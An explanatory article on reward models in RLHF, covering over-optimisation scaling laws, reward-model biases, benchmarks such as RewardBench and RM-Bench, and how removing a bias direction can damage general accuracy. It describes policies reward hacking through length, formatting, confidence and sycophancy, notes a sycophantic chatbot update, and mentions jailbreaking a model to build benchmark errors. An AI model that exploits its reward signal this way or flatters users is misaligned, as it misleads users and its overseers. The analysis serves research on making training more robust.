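# Making reward models resist over-optimisation: what targeted fixes cost in general capability

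## What is a reward model, and what goes wrong when it is over-optimised?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to reflect how good people would find the response. Chatbot developers use reward models because human judgement is slow and expensive. People compare a limited number of answers, the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and it then scores the far larger number of answers that a language model produces during training. The language model being trained is called the *policy*, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The score is only a proxy for what people want, so training can push the policy towards answers that score well for reasons other than their quality.

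### From preference pairs to a score

Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each a mark out of ten. The training data therefore consist of preference pairs: one prompt with two responses, of which an annotator has marked one as chosen and the other as rejected. To turn such comparisons into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a study of biases in reward models, give it in this form, where r is the score:

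P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that A would win about 82 out of 100 comparisons with B. If the scores were equal, σ would give 0.5, meaning either answer is equally likely to win.

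Training adjusts the network to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. If the annotator chose A, this loss is 0.20 and the network changes little. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.70, and the adjustment moves the two scores towards the opposite order. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same prediction and the same loss. A single score means nothing without another to compare it with. The loss also doesn't depend on *why* the annotator chose an answer, so any feature that helps to predict the choice will lower it.

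Most reward models begin life as language models. The developer takes off the layer that predicts the next word and puts a *reward head* in its place, usually a single vector w. The rest of the network reads the prompt and the response and produces a hidden state h, a long list of numbers that encodes what it has computed about the text. As Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, write it, the score is the dot product of the two:

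r = w·h

The head multiplies each number in h by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose h has just two coordinates, the first rising with correctness and the second with length, and w is (1.0, 0.5). A short, correct answer with h = (2.0, 1.0) scores 2.5, while a padded answer containing a mistake, with h = (1.5, 3.0), scores 3.0. Setting the second weight to zero corrects the ranking, because the scores become 2.0 and 1.5. This repair is harder in a real reward model, where h has hundreds or thousands of unlabelled coordinates and a property such as length tends to lie along a direction that mixes many of them.

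### How the score steers a policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual objective as the average reward minus β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those it started with, and β sets how heavily the objective penalises that drift. Best-of-N sampling leaves the weights unchanged. It draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. A reward model can also label data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a reinforcement-learning loop. The developer samples several responses, marks a high scorer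 as chosen and a low scorer as rejected, and trains on the pair. A flaw in the reward model can affect the final responses under any of these methods.

### The over-optimisation curve

Over-optimisation means optimising a policy for reward so far that the true quality of its responses stops improving or falls. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy earns more reward even on new prompts, but the higher reward no longer reflects progress towards the intended goal. In individual responses, this happens through reward hacking, where the policy gains reward from a feature that does not make the response better.

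*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the classic measurement of over-optimisation. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements the researchers wanted, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs. They then optimised policies against the proxies alone and tracked the gold model's score.

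The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

- best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to the policy's starting quality at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more gradually. The team settled on the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it still held when they extended the experiment to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training pairs gave higher gold scores, although below about 2,000 pairs the proxies hardly did better than chance. A KL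 penalty made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping early would have done, though the team warned that this result might depend on their settings.

For the gold score to fall and not just level off, the proxy's errors must get worse as the policy moves away from the answers on which the reward model was trained. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking high-scoring answers would partly mean picking lucky ones, but the true gain would still be a fixed proportion of the apparent gain (half, if the noise varied as much as the quality). Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example of an error that gets worse. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns that longer is better without limit, and optimisation will push the policy past the length at which that stops being true. Some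 errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy which adds the same constant to every score still ranks every answer correctly, even though its scores are wrong.

Those experiments are now dated, since they used policies from the GPT-3 family and a model in place of the human. Later work has kept the basic picture but qualified it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under common assumptions, the true reward in best-of-N has at most one turning point as N grows. With an imperfect proxy, the true reward can therefore rise and then fall, improve steadily, decline from the start, or fall and then rise. The rise and fall also occurs with current training methods. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports it for GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning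 algorithm, run against a Bradley–Terry reward model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used GRPO to train a model on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions dropped from 0.500 to 0.333. By the end of training, the answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods of the DPO family, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The study also tested a correction for length, which changed the trade-off between drift and win rate, but over-optimisation remained and may have got worse.

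Collecting more preference data seems to help only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where K is the KL divergence allowed, so the gain is limited either by how far the policy may move or by how much information the comparisons contain. The best gold reward they measured closely followed the square root of log M. Taken at face value, the formula implies that going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by about 40 per cent when K is not the limit. They tested only best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers, so the result may not hold when the policy's own weights are trained. Still, such a small gain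 from 500 times as much data makes fixing particular flaws look attractive.

### The common biases

Here, a bias is a reward model's tendency to overvalue some feature of a response. The pairs below illustrate four biases that researchers have tested repeatedly.

| Bias | Question | Plain answer | Answer that gains from the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | What are the benefits of exercise? | It strengthens the heart and muscles and lowers stress. | People who take up consistent physical activity, such as half an hour of jogging or cycling each day, may find over time that the heart works better, that the muscles gain in strength and that stress declines. |
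| Formatting | What are the benefits of exercise? | It is good for the heart, the bones and mood. | Benefits of exercise: (1) heart; (2) bones; (3) mood. |
| Confidence | What is the capital of Australia? | I'm not certain, but I think it is Canberra. | It is Sydney. |
| Agreement with the user (sycophancy) | I think the capital of Australia is Sydney. Is it? | No, it is Canberra. | Yes, you're right, it is Sydney. |

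The first two rows follow the method of Bharadwaj and colleagues, who rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature and leave the rest alone, then collected human verdicts on 100 pairs for each feature. The models they tested favoured the longer version in 60.1 per cent of pairs and the version with a list in 89.5 per cent. A strong preference for a feature is a fault only to the extent that people do not share it. People liked the lists too, and the reward models contradicted the human majority on formatting only about 15 per cent of the time. They did so more than half the time for needless jargon and for vagueness, two other features in the study.

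Some of this comes from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the collection used to train the tested reward models, annotators chose the structured answer in 65.5 per cent of the pairs where only one answer had structure. Many of those answers may have been better, but the loss does not distinguish quality from structure, so a model can lower it by giving structure itself a higher score.

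Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for the same kinds of fault in five reward models, four of them at or near the top of the field. On school mathematics, they compared a wrong answer of ordinary length with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). The oldest model scored the padded answers too highly. Several newer models showed *over-correction*, which means that so much of a bias has been removed that the model errs in the other direction. Their developers had curated the data to remove a preference for length, and the models ranked short wrong answers above long correct ones.

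All five reward models favoured answers that sounded confident or agreed with the user. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a correct answer cut the models' accuracy by 22.6 per cent on average. To test for agreement, the team used only questions on which a reward model ranked the right answer first when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update with a similar failure, which validated nearly anything a user said, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert says in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF that the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics.

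### Repairing a few flaws in a model that judges everything

The faults are patchy. Liu and colleagues tested eight reward models on pairs of a sound answer and a subtly spoiled one, and on average the models scored the sound answer higher in 68 to 84 per cent of pairs. Yet one model managed only 21 per cent where the spoiled answer had lost its proper caveats, while getting every pair right in another category. A developer who finds a hole like that has good reason to patch it and keep the rest of the model. The available patches fall into four broad kinds:

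- Fine-tuning on counterexamples trains the reward model further on pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature is the rejected one.
- Debiasing losses and reweighted data change the original training, so that the model gains less by relying on the feature.
- Editing the reward head finds the direction in the hidden state that carries the bias and subtracts it from w, with no further training.
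- Correction at scoring time leaves the weights as they are and adjusts either the finished score, for instance by taking off the part that length predicts, or the activity of particular neurons while the model runs.

Each of these repairs starts from a short list of known flaws and some examples. The repaired model then has to score answers to everything else people ask of a chatbot, from proofs and programs to requests the chatbot should refuse, using the same network and the same w. A fix that lowers the scores of answers that are long because they are padded can also lower the scores of answers that are long because they are thorough. Whether a repair is worth making therefore depends on how much of the flaw it removes and how well the model still ranks answers unrelated to that flaw.

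## How do benchmarks measure targeted robustness and general capability?

Developers check a repair with two kinds of test. A higher score on a *targeted set*, which contains preference pairs that researchers built around the flaw, suggests that the repair worked. Developers also use a *general benchmark*, which covers many kinds of prompt and isn't designed around the flaw, because a lower score there suggests that the repair did damage. Both tests usually measure *pairwise accuracy*, the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher, which would be about 50 per cent with random guessing.

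### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, put together the first widely used general benchmark. It has 2,985 pairs in four sections:

- Chat (358 pairs) sets good answers to ordinary requests against clearly worse ones, often from a weaker language model.
- Chat Hard (456 pairs) includes trick cases in which the rejected answer reads well but answers a slightly different question.
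- Safety (740 pairs) tests whether the model prefers a refusal when the request is dangerous, and a proper answer when a harmless request merely contains an alarming word.
- Reasoning (1,431 pairs) sets working code against buggy code and correct mathematics against incorrect.

In 2024 the best reward model scored 89.0 on RewardBench. The leader in December 2025 was INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model. It got 96.6 per cent right when *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested it on most of the benchmark, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also found that, among the best models, a higher RewardBench score was associated with worse results after training. Researchers still report the benchmark, usually alongside RM-Bench, as *Making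 Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) does. It remains useful for detecting severe damage, since a fix that breaks a model's ability to recognise correct code will still lower the score.

Reward models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) than on the original *RewardBench*. *RewardBench 2* gives the reward model four responses to each prompt, only one of them right, so guessing gets 25 per cent. The model earns the point only if it scores the right answer above the other three. A model that won each of those comparisons 90 per cent of the time, independently, would pick the right answer for only 73 per cent of prompts (0.9³). About 70 per cent of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots, and the team checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common tests of language models.

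The last column below gives the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that had the highest average in the table, 84.1.

| Domain | Prompts | What the right answer does | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids invented or mistaken facts | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
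| Maths | 183 | Reaches the correct result | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses, as the request warrants | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question that the user asked | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several correct answers | 81.2 |

Ties is the exception to the four-answer format. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a good reward model should rate all seven above every wrong one without rating red much higher than green. The Ties score also depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

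In a comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026), the leader's 84.1 is still the highest score for a model that outputs a single number. Skill-RM itself, which uses a 27-billion-parameter language model to work through written criteria before judging, scores 85.0. Model size matters a good deal. *PoEM* (2026) reports scores between 61 and 76 for five smaller models from the same Skywork family, trained on the same preference data.

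The overall score is a plain average of the six domain scores, so a prompt in a small domain affects it more than a prompt in a large one. If a repair made a model fail ten more instruction-following prompts, the overall score would fall by about one point. Ten more failures in Focus would lower it by a third of a point. A drop of one or two points can therefore mean a slight decline in every domain or a serious decline in one, and readers need the domain scores to tell the difference.

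### How RM-Bench is built

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model can detect a small but important error, including when the wrong answer looks more impressive. GPT-4o wrote both answers in most pairs, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising the stronger writer. For chat questions, the team used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's training) to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into a good answer, and people then checked both versions. For code and maths, GPT-4o attempted each problem several times, and the team kept one attempt that passed the unit tests or matched the known solution and one that didn't.

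In one example, the correct answer says in a sentence that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong answer 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66, above the correct answer's.

The benchmark applies that kind of change systematically. GPT-4o's original answers are detailed and use Markdown, the simple markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. GPT-4o strips out the markup to make a detailed plain-text version, then summarises that to make a concise one. Each prompt now has three correct answers and three incorrect ones, and every correct answer meets every incorrect answer, which gives nine comparisons:

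| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the Easy split, the better answer also has the richer style. In the Normal split the styles match, and in the Hard split the better answer has the plainer style. Each split's score is the average of its three cells, and the overall score is the average of the three split scores.

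The 1,327 prompts cover chat (129), code (228), maths (529) and safety (441), and the four domains count equally in the overall score. Answer length varies with style much more in some domains than in others. A correct chat answer grows from about 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the concise version to 423 in the Markdown version, while a correct code answer grows only from 503 to 664. A reward model's bias towards longer answers can therefore affect its chat score far more than its code score.

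Of the safety prompts, 284 make harmful requests. For these, the better response is a refusal, and the worse one, written by a Llama model without safeguards, complies. The other 157 prompts only sound harmful. For example, one asks how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the better response is a helpful answer and the worse one is a needless refusal. A reward model that scored every refusal above every answer would get all 284 harmful requests right and all 157 harmless ones wrong, but it would still score 64 per cent on safety because the benchmark pools the two groups by number of prompts. The two groups therefore need separate scores.

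### Why a high Hard score is not enough

A hypothetical reward model scores an answer's content, then adds one point for each step up in style, from concise to detailed to Markdown. Across 100 prompts, the content score alone puts the correct answer ahead on 70, by 2.5 points on 20 prompts, 1.5 on 25 and 0.5 on 25. It puts the correct answer behind on the other 30, by 0.5 points on 20 prompts and 1.5 on 10.

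When the styles match, the bonus cancels out and the model gets 70 prompts right. When the correct answer is one step plainer, the bonus puts it one point behind, so the model picks it only on the 45 prompts where it leads on content by more than a point. When the correct answer is two steps plainer, the model picks it on 20. The Hard split has two comparisons of one step and one of two steps, so Hard accuracy is (45 + 45 + 20) / 3, or about 37 per cent. On the Easy split the bonus goes to the correct answer, so accuracy is (90 + 90 + 100) / 3, or about 93 per cent. If the bonus were a penalty, the Easy and Hard accuracies would swap.

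| Invented reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges content, ignores style | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Judges content, adds a bonus for richer style | 93 | 70 | 37 | 67 |
| Judges content, subtracts a penalty for richer style | 37 | 70 | 93 | 67 |
| Ignores content, always picks the longer answer | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Ignores content, always picks the shorter answer | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

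The model with the penalty scores 23 points higher on Hard than the unbiased model, although it is no better at judging content and is worse overall. The highest Hard score in the table comes from a model that doesn't use the content of the answers.

Real models show both patterns. In the 2024 results, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.0 on Easy and 46.6 on Hard, below chance, while SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5 on Easy and 69.4 on Hard. A fix can also turn one pattern into the other. Shinoda and colleagues applied an existing correction to the reward model FsfairX, subtracting the part of the score that length predicts. Hard accuracy rose from 49.8 to 80.1 per cent, Easy accuracy fell from 88.4 to 59.6, and the overall score stayed at 71.3. The Hard results alone would show a 30-point improvement and miss the loss on Easy.

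Hard accuracy measures resistance to style and can't measure general capability on its own. Normal accuracy is a better measure of how well a model judges content, and a falling Easy score shows that a repair has gone too far. A high overall score is harder to reach by gaining accuracy on one split while losing it on another. The best overall score in 2024 was 70.1, and *Skill-RM* now lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B at 92.8. Even with perfect Easy and Normal scores, a model would need at least 78 on Hard to reach that average.

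### Two targeted sets

RM-Bench tests only length and Markdown. Other targeted sets, such as RewardHackBench and reWordBench, cover other flaws, and JudgeBiasBench is among the broadest. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, built it to cover twelve biases. Seven concern the surface of an answer: length, citations of authority, attractive formatting, assertiveness, sycophancy, emotional tone and concrete detail. Two more lead a model to mark down a good answer because its writer mentions, for example, being a woman or being black. The remaining three, including a preference for whichever answer comes first, apply only to judges that read both answers together, so they don't apply to a reward model that scores each answer separately.

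For each bias, the team drew 500 pairs from a large collection of human preference judgements. To make the surface tests, they used Gemini 2.0 Flash to reduce the feature in the chosen answer and add it to the rejected one, changing as little else as possible. They then used a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge the rewritten pairs, and discarded any pair where its choice differed from the original human one. Only 291 of the 500 length pairs remained, which suggests that it is hard to change an answer's length without changing its quality.

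The main measure is the Bias Sensitivity Rate:

BSR = pairs judged correctly before the rewrite but wrongly after it / all pairs judged correctly before the rewrite

If a model gets 80 of 100 original pairs right, then gets 16 of those 80 wrong after the rewrite, its BSR is 20 per cent. Leaving out the pairs it got wrong at the start helps to separate bias from inability to judge the pair. Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and a reward model from the RewardBench 2 project, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, were almost level on the original pairs, at 83.0 and 83.1 per cent, but their BSRs were 11.4 and 23.3 per cent respectively.

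One weakness of BSR is that it counts only verdicts that change from right to wrong. For the Skywork model, 288 verdicts changed that way and 243 changed from wrong to right. The net loss was 45 of 3,004 pairs, or 1.5 percentage points, and the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Much of that model's 11.4 per cent BSR may reflect close calls that any rewrite would have tipped either way. The weaker models in the study have a clearer problem.

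Rewritten text can also contain oddities that real answers lack. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with Arena-StyleConflict, which uses real answers and real votes. Its 1,000 pairs come from a public collection of about 140,000 comparisons in which people chose between two chatbots' replies. All are from single-turn English conversations that didn't involve code and had a clear winner. In each pair, the answer the voter rejected is at least 1.3 times as long as the preferred one and has at least as much Markdown. Five unrepaired reward models averaged 32.8 per cent on the set, ranging from 20.3 to 50.7, and most scored well below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

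That figure looks worse than it is, because the researchers kept only pairs in which voters chose the shorter answer. A model with a mild and often justified preference for longer answers will do badly on such a set. The selection also raises the share of mistaken votes. Suppose the longer answer is really better in 600 of 1,000 pairs and voters pick the wrong answer a fifth of the time. The shorter answer then wins in 440 pairs, and 120 of those wins, or 27 per cent, are mistakes. A perfect judge would score 73 per cent on those 440 pairs.

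A rule that always picks the shorter answer would score 100 per cent on Arena-StyleConflict. In JudgeBiasBench's surface tests, the unwanted feature is also always in the worse answer. *BiasReducer* relies on these two sets and the Hard split of RM-Bench for its main results, and a repair that overcorrects can score well on all three. The paper partly guards against this by limiting how much accuracy each edit can lose on ordinary preference pairs.

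### When the labels reward style

General benchmarks have the opposite problem if their answer key comes from human preferences. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a finding that people chose the longer response in 56 to 63 per cent of pairs across open preference datasets. A rule that always picks the longer response would get the same score on a test set with those proportions, without assessing the content. *RewardBench* gives a ceiling of 60 to 70 per cent for accuracy on some older human-labelled sets, because annotators disagree so often. Its original scoring included several such sets at half weight.

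A repaired model can therefore lose accuracy on human labels either because it has become a worse judge or because it no longer shares the annotators' preference for longer answers. Whether its overall score rises or falls can also depend on how often the longer answer is the better one. On RewardBench, FsfairX was right 95.1 per cent of the time when the better answer was longer and 77.9 per cent when it was shorter. In tests by Shinoda and colleagues, a simple length penalty changed those figures to 93.5 and 85.1, and the overall score rose by three points. If the penalty had the same effect on each kind of pair in a benchmark where the longer answer was better more than 81 per cent of the time, it would lower the overall score.

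Answer keys based on checkable correctness, which RM-Bench and much of RewardBench 2 have, avoid most of this. But in RM-Bench one answer in every pair is wrong or inappropriate, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a reward model can tell which of two good answers a reader would find clearer. A fix could destroy a reward model's ability to judge when a list or a fuller explanation helps without changing its Normal score. *UXBench Pro* (2026) makes the related criticism that existing benchmarks mainly measure correctness or usefulness for training and reveal little about what different users want. Detecting this loss requires human judgements on pairs where both answers are sound, including many where people preferred the longer one.

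## Why can removing a bias make a reward model worse elsewhere?

Removing a bias can make a reward model less accurate in three ways. The unwanted feature may be real evidence of quality, so a model that ignores it has less evidence to use. The internal direction that developers find for the bias may also carry information about quality, so subtracting it removes both. Further training can also overwrite useful information, because it changes weights that the model uses to score unrelated answers. But a lower benchmark score doesn't always mean that one of these has happened, because some of the lost points may have come from the bias itself.

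### When the bias is also evidence

Suppose the longer of two answers is better in 60 per cent of pairs, including pairs whose content the reward model can't tell apart. On those pairs, the model is right 60 per cent of the time if it picks the longer answer and 50 per cent if it guesses. If they make up a fifth of a benchmark, a fix that makes the model ignore length lowers its accuracy by two percentage points. A model that judged content better would have fewer such pairs, and if they made up only a twentieth of the benchmark, it would lose half a point.

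Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that this kind of trade-off can be unavoidable. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, when an adversary can alter every input slightly. In their invented task, one feature matches the correct label, say, 95 per cent of the time and is too large for the adversary to reverse. Many other features are each only weakly correlated with the label, but their average predicts it more than 99 per cent of the time. The adversary can shift each weak feature just enough to make the average predict the wrong label.

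A classifier has to use the faint features to exceed 95 per cent accuracy, and using them leaves it open to the attack. If it gets at least 1 − δ of ordinary inputs right, it can get at most δp/(1 − p) of the altered ones right. When p is 0.95, a classifier with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy can't exceed 19 per cent under attack, and one with 96 per cent can't exceed 76 per cent. More training data doesn't help, because the conflict is in the task itself.

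A policy in training is in a position rather like the adversary's, because it can make answers longer or more confident at little cost.

Later work disputed how far the theorem applies. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objected that the altered inputs in the invented task are not proper adversarial examples. They can look just like ordinary members of the other class, so a classifier that changes its answer is arguably right. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concluded that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic". Nearly identical images from different classes are rare in the test sets it examined, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. Current training methods would then be the cause of the losses in accuracy, which multiple studies cited in the survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) have found. But Tsipras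 and colleagues saw robust training *improve* ordinary accuracy when training examples were scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits. The benefit faded and then reversed as they added data.

Both objections matter for reward models. A model that can judge content well without the cue loses little accuracy by ignoring it. But if changing the cue also changes the quality of the answer, the model shouldn't ignore it. For example, adding missing steps to a proof makes it both longer and better.

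### What subtracting a direction does to the scores

A reward head computes r = w·h, where h is the hidden state. Let v be a vector of length 1 that points along the bias. An edit of strength α replaces w with

w′ = w − α(w·v)v

Here w·v measures how strongly the head rewards movement along v, and α = 1 removes that reward entirely. If the hidden states of two responses differ by Δh, the gap between their scores changes from w·Δh to

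w′·Δh = w·Δh − α(w·v)(v·Δh)

The edit therefore affects a pair only to the extent that its two responses differ along v. Multiplying out the new score of a single response gives

w′·h = w·h − α(w·v)(v·h) = w·(h − α(v·h)v)

The last expression is the *original* head applied to a hidden state that has lost a fraction α of its component along v. Editing the head, as HARVE does, therefore gives the same scores as projecting the direction out of the final hidden state, as Fein and colleagues do. This equivalence holds only when the head is linear and the projection is applied to the final hidden state. If the direction is removed at an earlier layer, the modified state passes through further nonlinear layers, and no change to w reproduces the result.

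In a small example, h has two coordinates, quality and style, and w = (1, 0.5), so the head gives style half the weight of quality when it should give it none. The first response is better in both pairs. In pair A, it leads by 1 in quality and 2 in style, so Δh = (1, 2). In pair B, it leads by 1 in quality but trails by 3 in style, so Δh = (1, −3). The head ranks a pair correctly when the reward gap is positive.

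| Edit | New weights | Gap in pair A | Gap in pair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.5) | 2 | −0.5 |
| v = (0, 1), α = 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| v = (0.6, 0.8), α = 0.5 | (0.7, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| v = (0.6, 0.8), α = 1 | (0.4, −0.3) | −0.2 | 1.3 |

Removing the pure style direction (0, 1) leaves a head that responds only to quality. The direction (0.6, 0.8) is mostly style but contains some quality. Removing it at half strength corrects B and keeps A correct. Removing it at full strength cuts the weight on quality to 0.4 and makes the weight on style negative, so the head gets B right but A wrong. A targeted test set made up of pairs like B would miss the new error and show complete success.

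*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes of over-correction. The first is overshoot, where the edit's direction is sound but the edit is too large, so a smaller one fixes it. With the pure direction, this happens only when α is above 1. The second is removing a partly informative feature, which rescaling generally can't fix.

The two-coordinate example makes the second problem look milder than it is. With the contaminated direction, α = 0.625 gives the weights (0.625, 0), which again rank every pair by quality alone, but only because the example has a single kind of quality. Suppose instead that the coordinates are correctness, clarity and style, with w = (1, 1, 0.5) and v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Bringing the weight on style to zero now leaves (0.625, 1, 0), so correctness counts for less than clarity. If two responses have the same style, and the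 first is better by 1 in correctness but worse by 0.8 in clarity, the edit reverses their ranking. The first response scores 0.2 higher than the second before the edit and 0.175 lower after it.

The best strength also varies between real models. Fein and colleagues added labels of low, medium or high confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether the model had the question right. They then removed the directions for those labels at several strengths. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at full strength (α = 1) but fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, it started at 0.35, was unchanged at α = 0.5 and fell to 0.13 at α = 1.

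### Lessons from concept erasure

The same geometric problem arose earlier in linear concept erasure, which tries to remove a property such as a person's gender from a model's internal representations. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative null-space projection, which trains a linear classifier to detect the property, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats with a new classifier. One round is often not enough because the property can still be partly detected from another direction, but each round discards more of the representation.

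*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection removing the difference between the two groups' average representations hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and disturbed the similarities between unrelated words less. *LEACE* (2023) proved that linear classifiers can predict a property no better than a constant guess exactly when the average representation is the same for every group, or equivalently, when the representation and the property have zero covariance.

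LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) satisfies that condition with the smallest possible average squared change to the representation. For a yes-or-no property, its formula reduces to

h − c × [c·Σ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [c·Σ⁻¹c]

where μ is the average hidden state, Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, and c is their covariance with the property. As *MidSteer* (2026) proves, plain subtraction of a direction is the special case in which the data have zero mean and Σ is the identity matrix. The formula then becomes the projection above, with α = 1 and v pointing along c. In real hidden states the coordinates are correlated, and LEACE takes those correlations into account.

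The amount of damage can depend heavily on the method. To remove information about parts of speech from BERT, an older language model, 20 rounds of null-space projection removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. Erasing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies lowered a profession classifier's accuracy from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. It also reduced the typical difference between the sexes in how often the classifier recognised a person's profession, from 0.198 to 0.084.

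Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, designed a projection that removes a concept while keeping the representation's covariance with the main task unchanged. They proved that if a developer refits the last layer without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), all projections that erase the same directions give the same predictions. The choice of projection does matter when the last layer is left unchanged, as in a reward-head edit.

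A better projection can't fix the harm done by completely erasing the wrong direction, because zero covariance requires the new weights to be at right angles to c. If c points along (0.6, 0.8), the only candidates in the two-coordinate example are multiples of (0.4, −0.3), and no positive multiple ranks pair A correctly.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, explain how such a direction arises. They studied images, but their algebra applies to any representation. A direction estimated by comparing examples with and without a property has two parts. One is the difference the property makes among examples with the same task label, which for a reward model means answers of the same quality. The other points along the task direction and grows as the property and the task become more strongly associated.

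Suppose good answers are 3 units higher than bad ones on the quality coordinate, and long answers are 2 units higher than short ones on the style coordinate. If 75 per cent of the long answers are good but only 25 per cent of the short ones are, the average long answer is 1.5 units higher in quality and 2 units higher in style. Scaled to a unit vector, that difference is (0.6, 0.8), the contaminated direction in the table. If the same share of long and short answers were good, the result would be (0, 1).

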